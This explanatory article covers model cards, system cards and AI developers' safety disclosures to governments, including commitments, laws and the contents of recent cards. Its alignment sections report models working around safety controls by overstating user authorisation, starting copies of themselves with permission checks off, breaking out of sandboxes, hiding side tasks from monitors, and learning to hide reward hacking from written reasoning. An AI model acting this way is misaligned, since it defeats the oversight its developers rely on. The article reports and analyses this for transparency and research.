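# Model cards and voluntary disclosure of safety information by AI developers to governments

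## What AI developers disclose about safety, and to whom

Companies that build advanced AI models disclose safety information in two main ways. They publish documents, most famously model cards and system cards, that describe what a model can do, how the company tested it and what risks emerged. They also share information privately with governments and outside testers, sometimes along with access to a model before its release. These disclosures began as voluntary, but the European Union, California and New York have since made some of them a legal requirement.

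Disclosure matters because developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, gives the main examples: what data a company used for training, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model performed on internal tests. Outsiders can rarely reproduce this knowledge because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing about 3.5 times a year, as they have since 2020, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than their public products, so outsiders who test the public products are testing weaker systems.

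Even full use of a model leaves outsiders without much of the relevant information. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper on disputes over AI, lists seven things that companies have and their challengers often lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, logs of how the system behaves in use, expertise, computing power and the technical tools for studying large models. Arguments about openness tend to focus on the model and the data, which are not enough to establish how a system behaves once people are using it.

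Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping a model secure. But withholding it can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted work without a licence, and outsiders usually cannot tell which reason applies. This leaves policymakers with what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". Rules made early, on little evidence, may be useless or harmful, but waiting leaves the public exposed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with aviation, where regulators may inspect a new aircraft technology thoroughly. It also notes that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models at all.

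### The model card

The model card grew out of an earlier and narrower concern that commercial machine-learning products worked worse for some groups of people than for others. Researchers in the 2010s discovered this only after the products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that came with these products gave buyers little warning.

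Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a remedy, which they presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Anyone releasing a trained model would attach a record of one or two pages with nine parts:

- Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is, what type of model it is, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that fall outside them.
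- Factors: the groups of people, instruments (such as types of camera) and conditions (such as lighting) across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them.
- Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results.
- Training data: the same for training, or a rough outline if the data are confidential.
- Quantitative analyses: the results for each group, and for combinations of groups.
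- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: anything left over, such as groups missing from the tests.

The quantitative analyses are central to the card. They give separate results by age, sex, skin type or whatever else is relevant, because an average score can hide a group for whom the model works badly. Mitchell and colleagues compare this with car crash tests, which began using dummies with typically female proportions only after researchers discovered that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries.

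One of Mitchell and colleagues' two worked examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. It lists uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures or describing a photograph to a blind person, and it rules out using the model to read people's emotions. The test results, on a public collection of celebrity portraits, vary by age and sex. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and it missed more of the real smiles of men in general. A buyer with a mixed audience would learn from these results to be careful. The portraits carried no labels for race or skin type, so Mitchell and colleagues could not report on the factor that had made Buolamwini's work famous. They list this gap under the caveats.

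"Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper that proposed model cards, acknowledges their limits. A company need not reveal proprietary training methods in a model card, and the card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. The paper says the format is unlikely to be standardised enough soon to prevent misleading results, deliberate or otherwise, and recommends other checks as well, including third-party audits.

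### From model card to system card

"Intended use" is harder to define for a large language model than for a smile detector, because a language model will attempt almost anything a user types. This also widens the range of possible harm. Developers still used the name "model card" for a while. *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) lists model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from the company OpenAI, alongside a "system card" for a preview of its image generator DALL-E 2.

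The term "system card" had a second, different origin. In February 2022, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed system cards in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* to show how a product's components interact and what data each uses. Their employer, Meta, introduced a prototype in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). It was aimed at everyday users who wondered how software ranks and recommends what they see, and did not cover dangerous capabilities.

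System cards became prominent in March 2023, when OpenAI attached one to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In a footnote, OpenAI credited model cards and earlier system cards, and explained that its card often considered the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card covers twelve areas of risk, among them cybersecurity and the spread of weapons. More than 50 outside experts, in fields from biological risk to law, tested the model for weaknesses. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so.

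Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to show whether a model would work equally well for everyone it was used on. The GPT-4 card is mostly about the harm that a person could do with the model, or that the model might do by itself, and unequal treatment of groups is only one of its twelve items. Readers also have to take more of the evidence on trust. The smile detector's results came from a public dataset, so another researcher could repeat the test. Much of the GPT-4 card describes how experts fared with an early, unreleased version that had few safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked the printed examples to illustrate particular concerns.

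A system card, whatever its title, is now the long safety document that a frontier developer publishes with a major release. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. The document relies heavily on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with harms such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

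### Who receives what

Some true details could help someone do harm if a company published them, and specialists call these information hazards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, gives this as a reason to expect less detailed public reports, because criminals and state actors already misuse AI systems and a full description of a safeguard can show them how to break it. Other details are harmless to the public but valuable to competitors. Developers therefore decide what to share with each recipient, rather than only whether to publish.

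| Audience | Documents | Access to models and staff |
|---|---|---|
| The public | System cards and other published reports | Ordinary use of released models |
| Customers | The same, plus anything their contract provides for | Use of released models in their own products, where they can run their own tests |
| Outside evaluators | The same, plus confidential documents if the company agrees | Sometimes pre-deployment access (use of a model before release) and answers from staff |
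| Governments | All of these, plus details too sensitive to publish | Pre-deployment access and meetings with staff, by agreement or under a law |

Anyone can criticise a public document, but the company has already removed whatever it thought too sensitive. A confidential document can include those details, but then only the recipient can judge them. An outsider with access to the model can check the company's claims directly, given enough time and skill. Conversation with staff is the least formal channel and often the only way to learn why the company made a particular design decision, but it leaves little for anyone else to examine.

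Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers share information about how they build and deploy their models, including future training runs, only with governments, because it is commercially sensitive. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two categories overlap, because a new technique for controlling how a model behaves can be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

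A company can also disclose the same fact in more detail to its government than to the public. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, gives the example of data centre security. The company could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached. Belfield expects this to take little extra work, since a company planning a training run already has the information.

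Three public bodies come up repeatedly as recipients. CAISI is the AI testing centre of the US Commerce Department, which founded it as the AI Safety Institute. Its official name since autumn 2026 has been *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as in the title of its NIST web page. It is the industry's main point of contact for testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

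The terms on which developers share information with a government can also be confidential. In August 2026 the White House and several of the companies concerned reviewed a draft framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. If it keeps to that plan, the public will not see what developers are asked or how they answer.

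### The White House and Seoul commitments

Some companies already disclosed safety information, but two sets of promises led governments to expect it. In the first, in July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

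Two of the eight commitments concern reporting. The companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release, covering safety tests, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find flaws. They promised to publish results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They also promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about emerging risks and attempts to bypass safeguards. This second commitment is much looser, and a company could meet it largely by joining a suitable forum.

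The July 2023 promise to publish reports also applied only to models more powerful than any yet released by anyone, so a company that trailed the leader did not have to publish one. The second-round text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied the promise instead to models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version covered a new model weaker than its predecessor.

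The second, more international set of promises was the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, and others had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

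Paragraph VII of the text, which AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces in full, covers disclosure. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". If they cannot publish information, they should still share it with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". The paragraph does not specify who decides what is disproportionate or appropriate, so in practice the company does. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so an American developer could keep to the wording without telling the British government anything.

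No government can enforce either set. On the day of the first announcement, an Associated Press report carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted the lack of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 White House signatories had kept their promises. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. It is hard to judge the companies' conduct from these scores, because most of the commitments did not require them to publish proof and a company with a low score may have done a good deal privately.

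At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The most recent American promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The auditor reports its findings to that committee, and none of the four measures requires a company to publish them. Trump called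 the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

### Voluntary, conditional and compulsory disclosure

Disclosure is voluntary when a company can stop without breaching a contract or a law. All the promises above are voluntary, as was the GPT-4 system card, which appeared four months before the first of them. According to Wang and colleagues, voluntary disclosure lets companies try different methods and follow one standard across countries with different legal systems, without treating every decision as a legal risk. But a company can also carry out only part of what it signed, or report on it too vaguely for anyone to check, and still get credit for signing.

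Disclosure is conditional when a company chooses to accept an obligation to disclose and must then meet it. The obligation may be part of a contract with an outside evaluator, a testing agreement with a body such as CAISI, or a code of practice such as the EU's for general-purpose AI. How binding it is depends on the wording and on whether the other party can do anything about a breach.

Disclosure is compulsory when a law requires it whether or not the company has agreed, but compulsory disclosures are not necessarily public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) covers models that companies use internally, often for AI research and sometimes without ever releasing them. It distinguishes what a developer might put in a system card from the non-public reports on internal use that go to regulators under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and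 the EU code. A model that is never released may never get a system card, so a confidential report could be the only account of it that anyone outside the company sees.

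## What a system card contains and how it is produced

A system card begins as test results that a company collects while training a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a useful example because it explains where its results came from. The two names refer to one model. Fable is the version for general use, with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

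### From testing to publication

During training, Anthropic saves copies of the model, called snapshots. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The results in the card come from the final snapshots except where noted. xAI (2025) used a "near-final" version for every test in its Grok 4 Fast card. Late training can change how a model behaves, so a result from an earlier version may not hold for the one people use.

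Anthropic runs most of the tests itself. Its staff also use the model in their own work before release, and the company monitors that use for bad behaviour by the model. Outside evaluators test versions of the model with safety training, versions without it, or both. Anthropic uses their findings to help judge risk and decide whether to launch, but it makes the final decision and writes the card, so it chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

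Anthropic then compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

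Companies publish safety documents at different points in a model's release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day the model went to a first group of selected customers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cybersecurity partners on 30 September, while taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access process, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. General release followed about two weeks later, the Italian news site Punto Informatico reported in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, so these partners had the model before the public had the full safety report.

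A developer can also publish several documents for different readers with a single release. OpenAI published a short safety overview with the Astra card that lists the main findings and refers readers to the card for more. For Argon, Google published a 14-page model card, a 217-page safety report and a blog post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The model card is the closest of these to the original idea. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes such cards as a source of "essential information". Google put its tests of that earlier model for severe risks in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). For Argon, those tests are part of the much broader safety report.

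| Document | Form and length | Safety topics include |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | One document of more than 200 pages | Weapons, automated AI research, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agents, alignment, model welfare |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | A 217-page safety report and a 14-page model card | Weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, safeguards, loss of control, alignment |
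| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A web page with a change log, and a short overview | Alignment, attempts to game oversight, harmful requests, protections for users under 18 |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | One model card | Potential for abuse, worrying tendencies, capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses |

### Training data and capability scores

Anthropic spends less than a page of its card on how it trained the model. It describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also says that its web crawler follows website owners' instructions and does not access password-protected pages, and that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. OpenAI is about as brief in its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It says that it trained the model, like its other models, on public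 internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers.

These descriptions hardly change from one model to the next. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi found no meaningful difference between the training summary in the newest Anthropic card and those in earlier cards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June 2026 models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, listed the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed, despite the system card's length. A reader cannot tell from phrases such as "public and private datasets" whether a particular book or test question was in the training data.

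A system card can reveal more about training outside the section with "training" in its title. In the alignment part of the Fable 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic reviews its training environments for signs that the model was cheating, lying or thinking about how it would be graded. Anthropic includes this review because it bears on whether the model can be trusted.

Capability scores take up 40 pages of the same card and cover many areas, including programming, mathematics, science, office work, health care and use of other languages. Outsiders can check this part more easily than any other, because many of the benchmarks are public and anyone can run them on a released model. Comparisons with other companies' models need more care, because two numbers in one chart may come from tests run under different conditions. Anthropic takes most of the figures for those models from their developers'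 own publications or from public leaderboards, and runs only some of the tests itself.

The choice of comparison also affects how good a result looks. After reading Google's two documents, thezvi complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such comparisons could overstate progress even if every number were correct.

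### Refusals, misuse and dangerous capabilities

Refusal tests measure how a model responds to requests that break the company's rules, and whether it refuses harmless ones. Anthropic tests single requests and longer conversations, and reports separately on child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and elections. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

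The model performed better on Anthropic's own chat site, where every conversation begins with standing safety instructions. A business that builds a product on the model writes its own instructions, so it may get behaviour closer to the weaker result.

Many of these scores are useful mainly for comparing a company's new model with its old one. For example, OpenAI's overview describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, some from real use and some from people trying to make the model misbehave. This is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how often Astra would fail in a hospital or a school, where the requests would be different. thezvi made a more basic complaint about Google's safety report, which was that many of the scores came with no way to tell what they meant.

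Dangerous-capability evaluations deal with rarer and more serious harm. In one exercise from the Mythos 5.2 card, quoted by thezvi, participants had 16 hours to complete a difficult research task with the model's help. One scenario concerned viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier model Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still poor at identifying which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

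Anthropic concluded that the model remained below CB-2. thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Without that information, readers can see scores rise from one card to the next but can't tell how close the next model is to the threshold.

Even a score in the danger range may not settle whether a model has reached a risk threshold. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range associated with a higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, saying the test had become too easy to tell strong models apart and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are sensible, but they mean that Anthropic's conclusion depended more on its interpretation of the test than on the score, and a reader would need the test itself to judge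 whether that was right.

Google words its findings more cautiously. In passages that thezvi quotes, it "cannot rule out" that Argon without safeguards is approaching thresholds for help with cyberattacks and with biological harm, and it says it has added safeguards in response. This wording lets Google act without first proving that the model is dangerous, but readers can't tell whether it found strong evidence of danger or only weak evidence of safety.

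### Alignment tests

Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend, including when no one is checking. It takes up 49 pages of the Fable 5.1 card, more than any other subject. Anthropic combines an automated audit of the model's behaviour with records of internal use, tests of honesty and studies of the model's internal workings. It looks for deception, sabotage, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and reward hacking (earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the grading). The card also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not independent evidence.

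While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. Very rarely, it started copies of itself with permission checks turned off. These events made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no sandbagging or long-term deception, but it also found that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Those skills make a model harder to monitor, so the lack of evidence of sandbagging or long-term deception is less reassuring.

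The results for the next version have a similar weakness. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

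That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also wrote more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. This is the main reason to doubt the 3.1% figure, and an outsider who saw only that figure would not know about it.

OpenAI's tests call for similar caution. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the alignment section to explain which tests it had built after training and how training related to its "honeypot" test, in which a model gets a tempting chance to misbehave. A model may pass a test that resembles its training and still fail in a new situation. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

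xAI takes a narrower approach to deception. In its April 2026 card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) defines it as the rate at which the model knowingly makes false statements that it intends others to believe. It measures this with a modified version of MASK, a set of questions about honesty. Anthropic also has a MASK section in its card, but because xAI changed the questions, readers cannot simply compare the two companies' scores.

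### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Much of this evidence depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. People or software can detect plans to cheat in this text. Google's Argon report describes how training can make this check less reliable, a finding that only the developer could have supplied.

The finding concerns a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A shortcut might be altering the test that checks a program instead of fixing the program. A penalty on the written reasoning can make a model stop taking shortcuts or stop writing about them, because either lowers the penalty.

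During training, the model mostly learned to stop writing about its shortcuts. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage of the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

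These figures measure different things. The 61% is a fall in how often certain words appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model took. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was not visible to whatever assigned the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

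An outsider could not have found this by testing Argon. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so no one outside Google could use the resulting model. To repeat the analysis, a researcher would need versions of the model from the beginning and end of training, its full written reasoning, and the exact scope of the penalty. Google could have left the episode out of the report without readers noticing.

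When a system card reports that a new model discusses cheating less often in its reasoning, the model may be cheating less, or it may have learned not to mention cheating. To tell which, a reader needs to know whether training penalised the reasoning. Google says, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that it avoids training directly against its monitors. It also urges other companies to keep reasoning readable.

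xAI's card for Grok 4.20 shows why the detail is important. During training, xAI has a language model judge how severe any undesirable behaviour is, and then lowers the reward for that attempt. If the judge sees only answers and actions, the method may discourage the behaviour itself. If the judge also reads the reasoning, Google's result suggests that the model could learn to hide it.

Google's evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, and it depends on Google's own method for deciding what counted as a shortcut. The effect in a full-sized training run could be larger or smaller. Avoiding the mistake also doesn't make a model's reasoning fully dependable. According to thezvi's summary of the report, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

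### Safeguards and outside testing

The safeguards part of a card usually lists the types of protection and reports how well they worked. Google's safeguards for Argon include classifiers that screen requests and answers, probes that examine activity inside the model, and monitors that read its reasoning. The general description takes up only five of the report's 217 pages, and tests of the protections against misuse take up another eight. thezvi wanted more detail and attributed the lack of it to trade secrets.

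Anthropic gives more detail on the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Its classifiers for Fable 5.1 deliberately block some harmless cybersecurity work to leave a margin for error, and the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards). For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by about 55% in early testing, while Anthropic described the safeguards as just as robust as before. Users can notice the drop in blocks, but they have to take the claim about robustness on trust unless Anthropic reveals which attacks it tried, some of which could be dangerous to publish.

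Outside testing gives readers a partial check on the company's account. One testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but still described it in the card. The UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

A list of testers does not show how much they tested, or which version. METR had an early version of the 5.2 model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. In the extracts that thezvi quotes, METR found the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable results, and thought it probably could not automate all of Anthropic's research. METR's conclusions were not fully independent, because some of the evidence came from Anthropic, including its report that the model did better than earlier ones on research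 tasks. thezvi inferred that METR could not run many tests of its own.

Google did not name its testers when it released Gemini 3, and thezvi pointed out that anonymous testers could not publicly confirm even the basic facts of Google's account. The Argon report has a general section on independent external testing and separate sections on such testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

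### Model welfare and the release decision

Anthropic's card discusses whether the model itself might have interests that matter morally, a subject absent from the original model card. The 27 pages on model welfare cover interviews with the model, its choices between tasks, and signs of distress during training and use. An appendix lists the interview questions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had a "mildly positive" view of its circumstances and that most of its negative expressions during use came after it failed at a task.

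In the interviews, the concern the model raised most often was that its answers might be worthless as evidence, because it may have learned in training to give positive ones. This concern is reasonable, because although the answers were consistent, they would also be consistent if the model had learned a set response.

The reasons for the release decision are spread across the card's conclusions on each risk. No section is devoted to the decision itself, even though most of the testing is done to inform it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, but still released the model. According to thezvi, Google's model card for Argon says that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds". Readers who do not know those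 thresholds can tell only that the model met Google's own requirements.

Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the company's own research. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic stated that use of the model did not double the pace of its progress. thezvi objected that the evidence could not support so firm a statement. The central estimate was 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave 2 or more.

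The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all. The threshold applies when the company either observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the card addressed the current model's effect. But someone who read only the system card would have concluded that Anthropic had not met one of its most important thresholds.

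Companies increasingly make these decisions by weighing many results together instead of applying a fixed rule to each. thezvi considers the practical decisions of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reasonable so far, but argues that the approach works only at a company that takes safety seriously. A system card can set out the evidence and the conclusion, but the weighing between them is the hardest step for an outsider to follow.

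### Corrections, minor versions and internal models

Companies revise system cards after publication, sometimes within a day. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 8 April it removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview, and corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of that organisation's report. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it in June. The errors included the wrong model name in several charts.

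Most of these changes are small, and a dated change log at the front of the card lists them. A more substantial change came in June, after Anthropic replaced a safeguard on using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models. According to the log, Anthropic updated the main description and deleted a footnote that no longer applied, but kept the account of the old safeguard where it was relevant to model welfare. The card now describes the product after this change, so anyone investigating the first few days after the launch needs the change log or an old copy.

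Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's cards, gives one date for each card, usually that of the latest update, and does not summarize what changed. The Gemini 3.1 Pro entry is dated 19 February 2026. In October, Cheng pointed to results showing that this model was better at controlling its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. A card can therefore go out of date even if the model does not change.

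For minor versions, companies either write a new card or refer back to an old one. Anthropic produced a full card for Fable 5 in June, for 5.1 in September and for 5.2 in November. Google's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for information on data processing, hardware and software. Referring back avoids repetition, but readers have to consult more than one document and trust that the older parts still apply.

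Anthropic does something similar with its argument about alignment risk. The system card for Mythos 5.2 records changes to the eight claims in the company's latest risk report, a separate document about the overall danger from its models. Greater capability weakened some of the claims, but Anthropic kept its conclusions. thezvi thinks this is the only practical method when releases come so often. The danger is that each model weakens the argument slightly, but never enough to make anyone reconsider all of it.

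A developer may release a model to a limited group without listing a model card for it. In late October 2026, Google began offering Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cyber defenders. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported that Carbon's safeguards build on Argon's and repeated several of Google's safety results. In late November, Argon was still the only Gemini 4 model in Google DeepMind's index of model cards.

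Anthropic's risk reports also cover some models that it has not released. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on unreleased models and on the review that takes place before staff begin using a model, and its assessment includes a model identified only as "Model 2". The Mythos 5.2 card also gave a capability score for an unnamed "internal model" that was stronger than any model on sale. Outsiders learned from the card that the model existed and roughly how capable it was, but they did not get the hundreds of pages that accompany a public release.

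## How tests for dangerous capabilities are reported

Companies usually report a dangerous-capability evaluation as a score followed by a conclusion. A system card might say that a model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly and is therefore not capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the questions covered, how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model, and what score would have worried the company, but many cards leave out some of this information.

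McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned the missing details into a checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, short for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Version 1, from August 2025, covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The eight authors include staff of METR and of SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests. They revised their drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

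The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups: three on threat relevance, nine on test construction and scoring, three on elicitation, three on model performance, five on baselines and five on interpretation. A report earns half a point on a criterion for giving the minimum information and a full point for giving nearly all the information. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests with and without a human baseline, so no test needs to meet all 28.

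The company's own report has to contain all the evidence. If a benchmark's paper gives human experts' scores and the company's report leaves them out, the report fails the criterion on those scores. This rule counts against companies that split the evidence for one release across several documents, but it lets readers find everything in one place.

### What the test measures

The criteria on threat relevance require a report to connect a test to a particular danger by describing, at a minimum, the type of person the company is worried about, the kind of weapon, and the AI capability that would help. In one example invented by McCaslin and colleagues, a small group has at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and laboratory technique would be a major obstacle for them. Without such a description, readers may take a test of textbook knowledge as evidence of whether the AI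 could help with practical laboratory work.

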